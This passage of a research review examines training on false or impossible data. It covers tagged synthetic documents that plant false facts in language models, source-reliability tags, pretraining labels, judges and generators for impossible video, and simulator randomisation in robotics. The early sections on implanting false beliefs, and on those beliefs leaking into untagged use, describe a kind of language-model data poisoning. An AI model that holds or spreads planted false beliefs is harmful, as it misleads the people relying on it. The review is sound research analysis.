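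The small effect on famous fiction suggests that the training may change how a model treats unfamiliar names. Many ordinary texts identify Hogwarts as fictional, but a model has no stored fact about orrenite and probably judges it by its unfamiliar name. Synthetic documents can present invented researchers, institutions and effects as real, so training on them may teach a model that unfamiliar names usually belong to real things. True documents about obscure subjects could have the same effect, and the comparison included no models trained on untagged true documents. The drop to 0.620 therefore can't be attributed to falsehood alone.

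### What the tag contributed

The tagged and untagged models also differed in much more than the tag:

| | Untagged models | Tagged model |
|---|---|---|
| False facts per model | 1 | 1,025 |
| Synthetic documents | 10,000 | About 497,000 |
| True documents | None | Some |
| Ordinary instructions with the original model's answers | None | About 29,000 |

The ordinary answers matter most. They trained the model to respond as the original model would when there was no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant fact. The reality questions also had no tag, so these answers protected the model in the condition being tested. They might have preserved much of its sense of reality even without tags on the documents.

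Another of Sutradhar and Roger's experiments supports this concern. When they trained a model on the tagged documents alone, it expressed false beliefs at a rate of 0.56 with no tag present. At higher learning rates, the figure rose to 0.67 and then 0.77. But at the learning rate they chose for the main model, it stayed at the original model's level.

Every document in the leaking version had a tag, so the data contained no examples of how to behave without one. The ordinary answers provided those examples. The tag may still have helped by giving the model a condition for separating the two kinds of behaviour. Training another model on the same documents and answers without the tags, then measuring its reality separation, would show how much the tag contributed.

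The training also seems to have weakened the models' internal response to false statements anywhere in the system prompt, with or without a tag. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into words, and counted terms such as "wrong" and "mistaken" among the ten strongest tokens. For untagged false statements, the count fell by about four-fifths, from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the models trained with tags. Inside the tag, it fell from 1.46 to almost zero. The results were similar when they refitted the lens to each trained model, so a poorly fitting lens probably doesn't explain the drop.

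### Sources with a record

A mark can also identify a claim's source. Models might learn which sources are reliable and give more weight to later claims from them. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) found evidence of this in a small artificial setting.

They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. A question might ask what "xyz" did, with the answer "Queen", while a separate definition, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", said who xyz was. The word "qwerty" here stands for a tag, which was a random string of six characters. The experiment had two stages:

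1. The researchers trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions and questions together. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with another tag never did.
2. They trained it on definitions of new aliases, using both tags but no questions. These definitions were all correct, so only the tags' earlier records distinguished them.

The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag, even though it had fitted both kinds of definition equally well during training. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters.

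How much the model relied on a definition also depended on how well its tag predicted accuracy. When half the definitions with each tag were right, the tags made no difference. When 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag were right and 95% of those with the other tag were wrong, the model relied more on wrong definitions with the reliable tag than on right ones with the other tag, so a trusted source's mistakes can be especially harmful.

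The model didn't completely ignore definitions with the distrusted tag. In the first stage, wrong definitions made its answers slightly worse than having no definitions. When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, which is hard to explain. When the researchers combined the two stages into one, it did better on definitions with the reliable tag.

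In a further test, they skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". When asked directly, the model linked aliases to names more strongly after "is" than after "is not". But "is" gave no advantage on questions about the person's life, such as where they had lived. Explicit negation evidently gave only partial protection, much like Slocum and colleagues' warnings.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the reliable tag may change how the model learns. After the first stage, the gradients for definitions with the reliable tag were more closely aligned with those for the matching questions, so learning such a definition would also improve the answers. A probe couldn't identify from the model's activations which tag had appeared with an alias's definition, so the model probably wasn't recalling the tag when it answered. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes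 the behaviour as the model inferring that a source is reliable because this best explains the rest of the data.

Slocum and colleagues found that how credible the documents looked had no comparable effect. They revised their documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all, and belief in the claims hardly changed. Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

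The two findings are compatible. The tags in the alias experiment had a perfect record, which the model could check against thousands of questions in the same data, but a famous university's name has no such record when all the documents repeat one claim. Slocum and colleagues might also have missed a small effect of credibility, because they used their full set of documents, which planted most claims successfully. A source's record seems to matter more than its prestige, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

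### Labels in pretraining

Finetuning gives a model limited evidence about what a mark means. A developer could instead label text from the start of pretraining, the initial training on a very large collection of text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues tried this with quality scores. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and the researchers put a label before it, good if the score reached a threshold and bad if it didn't. When generating text, they started with the good label and prevented the model from producing the bad one, according to Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024).

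Of the five methods compared, this conditional training best balanced avoiding unwanted text with keeping general ability. It also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by correction. The model can learn about language from bad text while learning to write such text only after the bad label. Training includes both good and bad text throughout, a contrast that Slocum and colleagues' documents lacked.

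The experiments covered offensive language, personal information and the style of Python code. None tested truth, although the researchers list falsehoods among the problems with internet text. Falsehoods are also harder to label. A scorer can often identify an insult or badly formatted code from the text alone, but a false date looks just like a true one. If the scorer missed a falsehood, the model would learn it as good text.

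Source labels for documents are much easier to obtain. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put web addresses before documents, then removed them near the end of training so the model would also work without them. This made pretraining up to 33% faster, and adding a suitable address to the prompt could reduce harmful outputs. The paper does not establish why the addresses help.

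Labels may help a model store useful information. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful text with seven times as much junk text, which carried little valuable knowledge. The model's capacity for useful knowledge fell by a factor of 20, even when it saw each useful fact 100 times. According to Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li also found that putting a fixed string before the useful documents made a model better at answering questions about them. Junk text need not be false, so this is only indirect evidence about impossible-world data.

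Labels can also make a model worse at inferring hidden properties of text from limited context. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on text from artificial grammars, with and without labels describing the hidden structure. The models trained with labels were worse at inferring that structure from short prompts. With longer prompts, they inferred it about as well as those trained without labels and did better on later tasks.

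Truth might work the same way. A model that could always read a "false" label in training might learn less about what false text looks like, and so be worse at recognising a short false claim without a label. Removing the labels late in training might restore some of this ability. Researchers could train one model on labelled falsehoods and another on the same data with the falsehoods deleted, then compare how well each distinguishes unlabelled possible claims from impossible ones.

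## Experiments with physically impossible video

A video of a ball rolling through a wall contains the evidence that something is wrong, unlike a false date in a text. Researchers have studied whether two kinds of model can use such evidence. Judges classify the events in a clip as possible or impossible, while generators produce new clips, usually from a written description. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the other, just as a language model can write valid text without being able to recognise invalid text.

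The impossible clips come from two sources. Some researchers stage an impossible event in a game engine or other simulator, so they can also make an almost identical clip that is possible. Others collect mistakes made by video generators, such as a duck that disappears in mid-air and reappears somewhere else. These are plentiful, but they may also contain blur, odd textures and other signs that they were generated. A model trained on them to judge whether a video is possible might learn to detect those signs instead of the impossible event.

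### Surprise at staged events

V-JEPA, a model from Meta, learned from ordinary videos with parts hidden. One network turns video into a representation, which is a set of numbers, and another predicts the representation of the hidden part from the visible part. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) used the trained model to calculate surprise:

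surprise = distance between the predicted and actual representations of the next frames

If a ball rolls behind a screen, the model should predict frames in which it comes out on the other side, and surprise should rise if it doesn't. Surprise should also rise if a ball rolls through a wall, because the model should predict that it will stop or bounce.

Some scenes are hard to predict even when nothing impossible happens, so the researchers compared two versions of the same scene. Some invented figures show why this matters:

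| Scene | Surprise, possible version | Surprise, impossible version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain room | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Busy street | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Choosing the more surprising clip correctly identifies the impossible one in both pairs. But no single cut-off for surprise can classify all four clips correctly, because the possible street scene is more surprising than the impossible event in the plain room. A model can therefore do well on pairs but still classify single clips poorly.

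V-JEPA identified the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a test with simple simulated scenes. It scored 66% and 62% on two other tests, GRASP and InfLevel. Untrained networks scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video did better than chance on IntPhys.

The model did better on vanishing objects than on objects that pass through each other. Garrido and colleagues trained a smaller version five times and compared it with untrained networks. On vanishing objects, the trained versions averaged 71% on the GRASP test and 72% on InfLevel, against 54% and 53% for the untrained networks. On violations of solidity, such as a ball rolling through a wall, they did not clearly beat the untrained networks on either test.

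*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder with realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are hidden. Each scene has four clips. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle, and either changes course or carries straight on. The impossible clips are those in which the ball carries straight on despite the obstacle or changes course without one, so neither the obstacle nor the ball's path alone is enough to identify them.

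| Judge | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B, a generator used as a judge | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

The models' scores on IntPhys 2 are slightly inflated because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

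V-JEPA may have learned something about objects despite the drop from 98% to 54%. It processes only a short stretch of video at a time, and once it no longer has information about a hidden ball, it has no basis for predicting that the ball will reappear. V-JEPA 2 did no worse on the most realistic scenes (59%) than on the simplest ones (54%), so limited memory may be a better explanation than visual complexity.

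*Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* also raises doubts about V-JEPA's earlier 98% score on IntPhys. It describes a test with altered clips. Mirroring a clip from left to right breaks no physical law, but turning it upside down makes objects fall upwards, and playing it backwards can also make the motion implausible. On clips from GRASP, V-JEPA correctly registered surprise at the upside-down and reversed versions but not the mirrored ones. On clips from IntPhys, it registered surprise only at the mirrored versions.

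A model can detect some impossible events without any training on video. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) used four image encoders, which are models that turn a picture into a representation, all trained only on still images. They measured how smoothly the representation changed from frame to frame, and treated the less regular clip in each pair as the impossible one. Each encoder scored between 59% and 62% on IntPhys 2, slightly above V-JEPA 2. The researchers do not claim that the encoders represent physics. Their measures also give the same result when a clip is played backwards, so the method could not distinguish a glass breaking from a glass reassembling itself.

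Internò and colleagues report 93% accuracy on IntPhys 2 when they combine the four encoders by using the answer of the most confident one. This figure needs caution because their own breakdown by difficulty gives individual encoders only 50% to 62%, and the combined score is close to what they would get by counting a pair as correct whenever any of the four was right. Counted that way, four independent encoders with 60% accuracy would score 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%.

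### Training judges on implausible clips

Models that answer questions about video tend to classify every video as plausible. In *TRAVL*, Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this by training models on 3,482 clips and 19,708 questions and answers about them. The 1,961 plausible clips were all real. They made most of the 1,521 implausible ones by giving commercial video generators the first frame and a description of a real clip. Nearly all the generated clips contained an impossible event, although the researchers had not asked for one, and people wrote down what went wrong and when.

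Many video models process each frame separately, which makes motion hard to follow. TRAVL also changes the model by adding one component that compares different parts of the same frame and another that follows each part along its path through the clip. Training adjusts only these components and the layer that passes their output to the language model.

The researchers paired 150 real clips with implausible counterparts that began with the same frame. People checked whether each model's account of a clip was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best existing model tested, was right about all the real clips but only 41% of the implausible ones. The next table gives the results for LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, including those for when it only had to label each clip plausible or implausible.

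| LLaVA-NeXT | Label correct, real | Label correct, implausible | Account correct, real | Account correct, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98.7% | 10.0% | 98.7% | 3.3% |
| Trained on the clips | 45.3% | 83.3% | 45.3% | 34.0% |
| Trained on the clips, with TRAVL's components | 57.3% | 84.0% | 47.3% | 52.7% |

Averaged over the two halves, the accuracy of the labels rose from 54% to 71% with the full method, so the model got better at distinguishing real clips from impossible ones. But it also called clips implausible much more often, including 43% of the real ones, up from 1%. On the harder task of giving a correct account, the average went from 51% to 50%. Motamed and colleagues point out that the original model's high score on real clips is misleading, because it called nearly everything plausible. That is fair, but the trained model's false alarms would still be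 a serious problem for anyone using it to check videos.

The model may also have learned less about physics than its labels suggest. Every implausible clip in the training and test data came from a generator, and every plausible clip was real. A model could label all 300 test clips correctly just by recognising generated footage. The accounts are better evidence, because a model has to identify the event to get them right.

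### Real footage and generated footage

Wang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *PhyDetEx*, found that what a model assumes about the source of a clip strongly affects its verdict. They used an existing test, Impossible Videos, in which the implausible clips are again generated and the plausible ones real. They changed only what the prompt told the model, here InternVL2.5 with 26 billion parameters:

| What the prompt said about the source | Implausible clips identified | Plausible clips accepted |
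|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 78% |
| The clip may be AI-generated | 82% | 60% |
| The clip is AI-generated | 90% | 52% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has physical knowledge but doesn't apply it to clips it takes to be real. Its explanations did improve with the stronger prompts. However, the average of the two columns stayed at 71% or 72%, so the prompts mainly made the model more likely to answer "implausible", not better at telling the two kinds of clip apart.

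The researchers built 2,588 training pairs to break the link between whether a clip is real or generated and whether it is plausible. They took a real clip, had a language model rewrite its caption to include an impossible event, and generated a video from the new caption. Another model discarded videos in which the impossible event did not appear. The clips in each pair have similar settings and subjects, so a model can't succeed by learning that, say, surfing scenes are usually plausible. But the plausible clip is always real and the implausible one is always generated, so a model can still succeed by learning to tell real video from generated video.

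Their test set is better designed, because 102 of its 250 plausible clips are generated. The trained judge, PhyDetEx, accepted 89.2% of the plausible clips (223). Even if all 27 it rejected were generated, it accepted at least 75 of the 102. It also rejected 75.6% of the implausible clips, all of which were generated, so it can't have been relying only on whether a clip was real. Before training, the model rejected 57.2% of the implausible clips and accepted 86.4% of the plausible ones, so it improved on both.

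Video quality could still explain part of this result. A small generator with 1.3 billion parameters made 195 of the 250 implausible clips, while the researchers describe the plausible generated clips as high-quality. A judge might have learned to tell crude generated video from polished.

The balance of the training data had a very large effect on the verdicts. The figures below are for Impossible Videos:

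| Training data | Implausible clips identified | Plausible clips accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 69.8% |
| Implausible clips only | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Some pairs replaced with unrelated clips | 2.4% | 99.8% |
| 2,000 pairs | 98.3% | 70.8% |
| 2,588 pairs | 86.4% | 87.1% |

The second row is expected from a model that has seen only one label. The difference between the last two rows is more worrying, because the smaller set was a random sample of the larger one. If adding 588 pairs of the same kind can change the verdicts this much, the judge's tendency to answer "implausible" is probably not very stable. Its confidence would need a separate check before anyone treated it as a probability.

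When the clips under both labels are generated, a model can't infer the label from a clip's source. In *WorldPhy*, Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had people rate about 2,000 generated robot videos on six physical criteria, such as whether objects passed through each other, and on whether the robot followed its instructions. They trained a 9-billion-parameter judge on most of the more than 12,000 usable ratings, giving extra weight to violations because the model tended to overlook small ones.

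The judge agreed with people on 73.7% of the 1,400 ratings kept for testing, which were split evenly between violations and acceptable cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best general model tested, agreed on 71.1%, and Qwen3.5-27B, a larger relative of the judge without the special training, agreed on 57.1%. The judge also chose the video that people preferred in 39 of 50 pairs from generators in its training data and 38 of 50 pairs from other generators. This is the best evidence so far that implausible clips can teach a judge something other than how to spot generated footage, although the advantage over the best general model is small.

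All three judges were trained and tested on generated video, so it is unclear whether any of them would recognise the impossible events staged in IntPhys 2, where the possible and impossible clips come from the same game engine.

### Training generators to avoid implausible clips

Video generators learn by imitating footage, which they can do quite well without learning general laws. Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that generators trained on simulated moving and colliding shapes were accurate in situations like those in the training data. In situations outside that range, they failed and tended to copy the nearest training example instead of applying the law that all the examples followed.

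Generators also do badly when researchers use them to judge which videos are possible. LikePhys, a 2025 test, has 650 pairs of simulated clips, each with one possible clip and one that contains a staged violation, such as reversed gravity. A generator passes if it gives the possible clip a higher likelihood. According to results collected by Internò and colleagues, twelve generators did so in only 39% to 56% of cases. Like the probabilities that language models give to sentences, these likelihoods can fail to reflect what a model has learned.

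Direct preference optimisation can use implausible clips as the rejected examples. Wang and colleagues tried this on Wan2.1, an open generator with 1.3 billion parameters:

1. The generator made 12 clips for each prompt.
2. PhyDetEx judged each clip.
3. The clip that PhyDetEx most confidently called plausible became the preferred example, and the one it most confidently called implausible became the rejected example. If all 12 got the same verdict, the least certain clip filled the empty place.
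4. The researchers trained the generator on 2,500 such pairs, with a second loss to stop the picture quality from collapsing.

The generator's score for physical common sense on VideoPhy, a separate test, rose from 36.2 to 37.6. When the researchers chose the pairs with the same judge before its special training, the score fell to 35.9. These results are consistent with a better judge producing better training pairs, but the differences are so small that they could be due to chance. Because of step 3, some rejected clips may also have been plausible, which would weaken the training.

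### Steering and selection without training

A generator can also use a description of an impossible outcome without being trained on it. Most current video generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. In *Enhancing Physical Plausibility in Video Generation by Reasoning the Implausibility*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model work out what should happen in a requested scene, then describe a version that breaks the relevant physical law. For water vapour meeting cold glass, the model described droplets covering the glass from the start instead of condensing gradually.

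The generator then runs twice in parallel, once with the user's prompt and once with the impossible description. If n₊ and n₋ are the two predictions of the noise to remove, the method uses

n₊ + λ × (n₊ − n₋) ÷ ‖n₊ − n₋‖

where ‖n₊ − n₋‖ is the size of the difference and λ sets the strength of the push away from the impossible version. An older technique, negative prompting, leaves out the division. The two predictions are nearly the same in the early steps, so the push is then very weak, and the generator has settled the layout of the scene by the time it grows. Dividing by the size keeps the push equally strong throughout.

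| Generator | PhyGenBench, before → after | VideoPhy physics score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1-14B | 0.40 → 0.50 | 0.35 → 0.35 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.47 → 0.49 | 0.39 → 0.40 |

PhyGenBench has 160 prompts that cover 27 physical laws. Hao and colleagues suggest that VideoPhy misses some of the improvement because its automatic scorer isn't given the prompt. They may be right, but then the case for the method depends mostly on one generator and one test.

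The gain from steering also depends less on the impossible descriptions than the paper's title suggests. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with the generator's standard negative prompt, Wan2.1-14B still reached 0.47. Most of the gain therefore came from the new steering method, and describing the specific violation added only 0.03. On VideoPhy, neither steering nor preference training changed the physics score by more than about 1.5 points out of 100. The experiments used different generators, so they can't show which method works better.

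Generating many clips and keeping the best one had a larger effect. Internò and colleagues had MAGI-1, a generator with 24 billion parameters, continue real videos from Physics-IQ, a test that compares each continuation with what actually happened next. Using their image encoders to choose the most regular of 16 clips raised the score from 50.0 to 64.5. Choosing by V-JEPA 2's prediction error gave 62.3, and always choosing the highest-scoring clip would have given 72.9. Neither method needs impossible training data, but both require generating 16 clips instead of one. The results suggest that MAGI-1 could often produce a plausible continuation but did not do so reliably.

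A generator can get a higher plausibility score by producing less movement or simpler actions, because a still scene breaks few physical laws. The clips that Internò and colleagues selected contained less movement. Wang and colleagues found that the smallest version of Wan2.1 was judged plausible as often as a newer model ten times its size, apparently because it produced simpler actions. Physics-IQ partly reduces this problem by comparing each clip with real motion.

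### Filtering unphysical footage

Cartoons and video games show many events that couldn't happen, and a video generator trained on them imitates those events just as it does real footage. Some developers therefore remove such clips from the training data. NVIDIA's 2025 paper on Cosmos, its family of models for predicting how physical scenes develop, describes a classifier that sorts clips by type. The company used it to exclude animation, game footage and abstract patterns, which it thought could lead to unrealistic motion.

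Filtering was not enough to make the generator physically reliable. In Hao and colleagues' comparison, a Cosmos model from 2025 scored 0.24 on PhyGenBench, the lowest of the generators listed. The generators also differed in their design and in the rest of their training data, so its low score can't be attributed to filtering. To find out what filtering does, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical generators, one with the unphysical footage and one without it. They could train a third with that footage labelled as animation or a game, as in Korbak and colleagues' work with labelled text.

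### Generated robot videos in 2026

Recent generators make far fewer obvious mistakes but still handle contact between objects poorly. Chu and colleagues tested 13 of them as world models for robotics, where developers use generated video to train robots or preview the result of an action. Each of the 300 tasks supplied a first frame and an instruction, and the trained judge scored each resulting video from 0 to 1 on seven criteria. The test covers only the generators' own mistakes and includes no staged impossible events.

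| Model | Total, out of 7 | Contact | Support and motion | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 | 6.60 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| MiniMax H3 | 6.56 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 6.55 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Cosmos 3 | 4.93 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| LTX-2.5 Distilled | 4.08 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 1.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

Contact and support were the two weakest criteria for all 13 models. For example, a video fails on contact if an object rises while the gripper closes on empty space, and on support if an object hovers with nothing beneath it. LTX-2.5 Distilled followed 89% of its instructions but got contact right in only 39% of its videos, so a generator can often show the requested result without a believable cause. That would be a particular problem for training robots, which must learn which movements produce the result.

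The judge agreed with people least often on these same two criteria, at 70% for contact and 66% for support. If it wrongly flagged 15% of acceptable videos, a flawless generator would score 0.85, about the same as the top three generators. The scores therefore show large differences between generators much more reliably than they show how often the best ones still fail.

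## Experiments with altered physics in simulators

Video generators break physical laws by accident, and differently from clip to clip. A simulator can apply an altered law consistently, so a model that watches for a moment may be able to work out which law holds. Gravity is the simplest case. An object dropped from a height h under gravity g lands after √(2h ÷ g) seconds, which gives these times for a drop of 1.25 m:

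| Gravity (m/s²) | Movement in the first 0.2 seconds | Time to land |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 m down | 0.71 seconds |
| 9.8 (Earth) | 0.20 m down | 0.51 seconds |
| 15 | 0.30 m down | 0.41 seconds |
| 9.8, but upwards | 0.20 m up | never lands |

A predictor trained only with a gravity of 5 would confidently predict 0.71 seconds, which is wrong on Earth. If it were instead trained equally often in the three worlds where objects fall, with no information about which one it was in, its best forecast would give each world's time a probability of one third, which is underconfident on Earth. If it had to predict a single time, the average of 0.54 seconds would minimise its squared error but be wrong in all three worlds.

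A predictor given the first 0.2 seconds of motion can infer gravity from the distance fallen and predict the landing almost exactly, so it does not need to hedge. Like the mark on a false document, the early motion indicates which part of the training applies. Unlike the mark, it is still available when the model is used in the real world.

An object that rises gives just as clear a signal, but training in the three falling worlds doesn't determine what the predictor will forecast for it. A predictor that had learned the general relation between early and later motion could forecast that the object keeps rising. But a predictor that had learned to choose among three cases might still forecast a landing. If the rising world were added to the training data with no clue to which world an object was in, and half the objects fell while half rose at the same rate, the best single forecast would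 be an object that hovers, which happens in neither world.

The robotics experiments below change the size of physical quantities and keep the laws. Gravity may be too weak, but objects still fall.

### Random textures

Training a robot in the real world is slow and can damage the robot, so developers often train in simulation first. But a simulator never matches reality exactly, and a model may come to depend on the differences. Domain randomisation addresses this by training the model across many simulators that each differ from reality in different ways.

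In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained networks to locate simple shapes on a table, using simulated images in which every surface had a random colour, gradient or checked pattern. The lights, the camera position and the other objects on the table also varied. On 480 real photographs, the networks located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot using two of the most accurate networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

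Accuracy depended on the variety of the training images. It fell sharply when the images used fewer than 1,000 sets of textures. When the training scenes contained only the target object, the average error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives the formal reason. If the right answer doesn't depend on texture, and texture varies at random, minimising the average loss encourages the network to ignore texture. Editing film reviews similarly made the word "sports" useless for predicting a verdict. The labels are correct here too, because each object is at its labelled position even though the tables look unrealistic.

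### Random friction, mass and gravity

The right push depends on friction, so a robot needs either a way of pushing that works at any level of friction or a way to find out the level as it pushes.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target. They varied 95 quantities between attempts. For example, the mass of each part of the arm ranged from a quarter to four times its normal value, and the puck's friction varied by a factor of 50. They then tested several policies, the learned rules that choose the arm's movements, on the real arm without further training.

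| Policy | Success in varied simulators | Success on the real arm | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, trained in one simulator | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| No memory, trained in varied simulators | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Sees the last eight states and actions, varied simulators | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Learned memory, varied simulators | 91% | 89% | 28 |

The first two rows are good evidence that randomisation helps, even with so few attempts. The benefit of memory is less certain, since the difference between 67% of 12 attempts and 89% of 28 could easily be due to chance.

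Peng and colleagues also retrained the policy that had memory while holding some quantities fixed. Without random delays between actions, success on the real arm fell from 89% to 29%, and without simulated sensor noise it fell to 25%. Fixing the masses of the arm's parts lowered it only to 64%. Much of the benefit therefore came from imitating faults that real machines have and clean simulators leave out, rather than from training on impossible data.

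Randomisation also makes a simulator's quirks harder to exploit. Peng and colleagues note that policies tend to use these quirks to do things that would fail in reality. A trick that depends on one exact level of friction stops working when friction changes between attempts. A policy could still exploit a flaw shared by all the simulators.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI's robotics team let the ranges of the simulator's physical quantities grow during training. The policy started training in one simulator calibrated to the real hand. The training program regularly tested the policy with one quantity at the edge of its range, then widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s².

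The team compared this method with manually set ranges, using the easier task of turning a block to a series of target positions. Both policies trained for about 14 days with the same settings. In simulation, the policy trained with manual ranges averaged 42.5 turns before failing, out of a maximum of 50, and the one trained with automatic ranges averaged 40.5. On the real hand, the policy trained with manual ranges averaged 2.7 turns and the other averaged 13.3. Success in the simulator was evidently a poor predictor of which policy would work outside it.

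A policy trained for longer, on more computers and with even wider ranges, averaged 32.0 turns on the real hand. The extra training may account for some of that improvement. The best Rubik's cube policy completed a task equivalent to solving a fully scrambled cube in 2 of 10 attempts when sensors inside the cube measured how its faces had turned, and in none when it used cameras alone.

### The cost of wide ranges

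When the OpenAI team trained policies from scratch with fixed ranges, those with the widest ranges took longest to learn. The team suspects that with a hard enough task and wide enough ranges, a policy would succeed too rarely to learn anything. Gradually widening the ranges reduced this problem, but the cube policy still used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

A model that can't infer which physics applies also predicts less accurately. If gravity varies only between 9 and 11 m/s², the fall times for the 1.25 m drop span 0.05 seconds. If it varies between 5 and 15 m/s², they span 0.30 seconds, so the model must spread its forecast over a range six times as wide. A model with memory loses accuracy only until it has inferred the physics. The OpenAI policy took about 1.6 seconds longer on its first flip of the cube than on later ones, which took about 4 seconds each.

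According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), developers usually calibrate a simulator to the real system first, then vary its physics so that the range of simulated conditions includes the real ones. Extending that range to objects that fall upwards would add to the training burden without making any of the simulators more realistic.

*World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) published seven years after the robot hand, lists the gap between simulation and reality among the field's persistent challenges. It also lists prediction errors that compound when a model builds on its own predictions.

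### Planning from states that cannot occur

Learned simulators can invent situations as well as get quantities wrong. Some agents use such a simulator to practise between real actions, an approach called Dyna. The agent keeps an estimate of how valuable each action is and, after a real or imagined step, moves that estimate towards

reward + γ × value of the best action in the next state

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, describe what can happen when the next state is one that could never occur.

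Their example is a grid surrounded by a border that the agent can't enter. Moving west almost always lowers the agent's horizontal position by one, so a neural network may predict the same change when the agent is next to the border and place it inside the wall. Real experience never updates the value of being there, so that value depends on the model's starting point and on how the network generalises, as the score for lava does in the noise-contrastive example.

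Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, the goal gives a reward of 1, and the agent is five steps away. Heading for the goal is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If the state inside the wall still has its optimistic starting value of 1, walking into the wall appears to be worth 0.9, so the agent heads for the wall. Bumping into it lowers that estimate, but further planning can raise it again until the learned simulator represents the wall correctly. The agent may eventually correct the error through experience in a small grid, but in a complicated world it can't visit every place where its simulator is wrong.

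The proposed remedy is to simulate backwards. The agent starts from a state it has visited, imagines earlier states that could have led there, and updates their values using the real state's value. The simulator may still produce impossible states, but the agent no longer uses their arbitrary values to update other states. Some risk remains, because updating an impossible state's value can also change a network's estimates for similar real states. In experiments on the grid and three standard control tasks, Aminmansour and colleagues found this method more robust to simulator errors than the three alternatives they tested.

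In the robot experiments, a policy tried its actions in each false world and received the consequences, whereas the value assigned to the square inside the wall was not learned from any consequences. This difference seems to matter more than how unrealistic the data is, since a robot hand trained at a gravity of 6 learned useful behaviour, while a single false square in an otherwise accurate grid can lead an agent to act wrongly.

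### Recombining real experience

Developers can also make new training data from real recordings by swapping parts of a scene that don't affect each other, as in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (2020). If two balls roll at opposite ends of a table, developers can combine the left ball from one recording with the right ball from another. The new scene never happened, but it could have, and the outcome is correct for both balls.

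Parts of different recordings can be safely combined only if they are independent at that moment. Suppose one recording shows a ball rolling alone from left to right along a narrow track, and another shows a ball rolling alone from right to left. Combining the two would show the balls passing through each other, and the training data would present this as a real outcome. A model trained to imitate many such scenes would learn that solid objects can overlap, just as a language model learns a falsehood when nothing marks it as false.

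Two balls may move independently at one moment and collide at the next, so the method looks for local independence, which holds only in particular situations. Similarly, changing one word in a text can make the rest of the passage inconsistent, but recombining physical motions incorrectly can produce motion that breaks a law of nature.

### What would have happened under another action

Some counterfactual questions have answers that obey real physics but don't appear in any recording. For example, suppose a boat steers north and a hidden current carries it off course. Where would it have ended up if it had steered east in the same current?

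*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a world model trained only on what happened can't answer such questions on its own, however much data it has. The proof uses an example in which the outcome of action A is a number U, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Action B would have given U as well in one possible world, and 1 − U in another. Each action has the same spread of outcomes in both worlds. But if A gave 0.2, B would have given 0.2 in the first world and 0.8 in the second. The data can't distinguish the two worlds because each event records the result of only one action.

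A generative model that produces realistic outcomes still has this problem. It can infer the random noise behind an observed outcome and reuse that noise with another action, but the training data doesn't establish that the same noise represents the same current under both actions.

The paper proposes a correction that needs no further training:

estimated outcome = observed outcome + prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken

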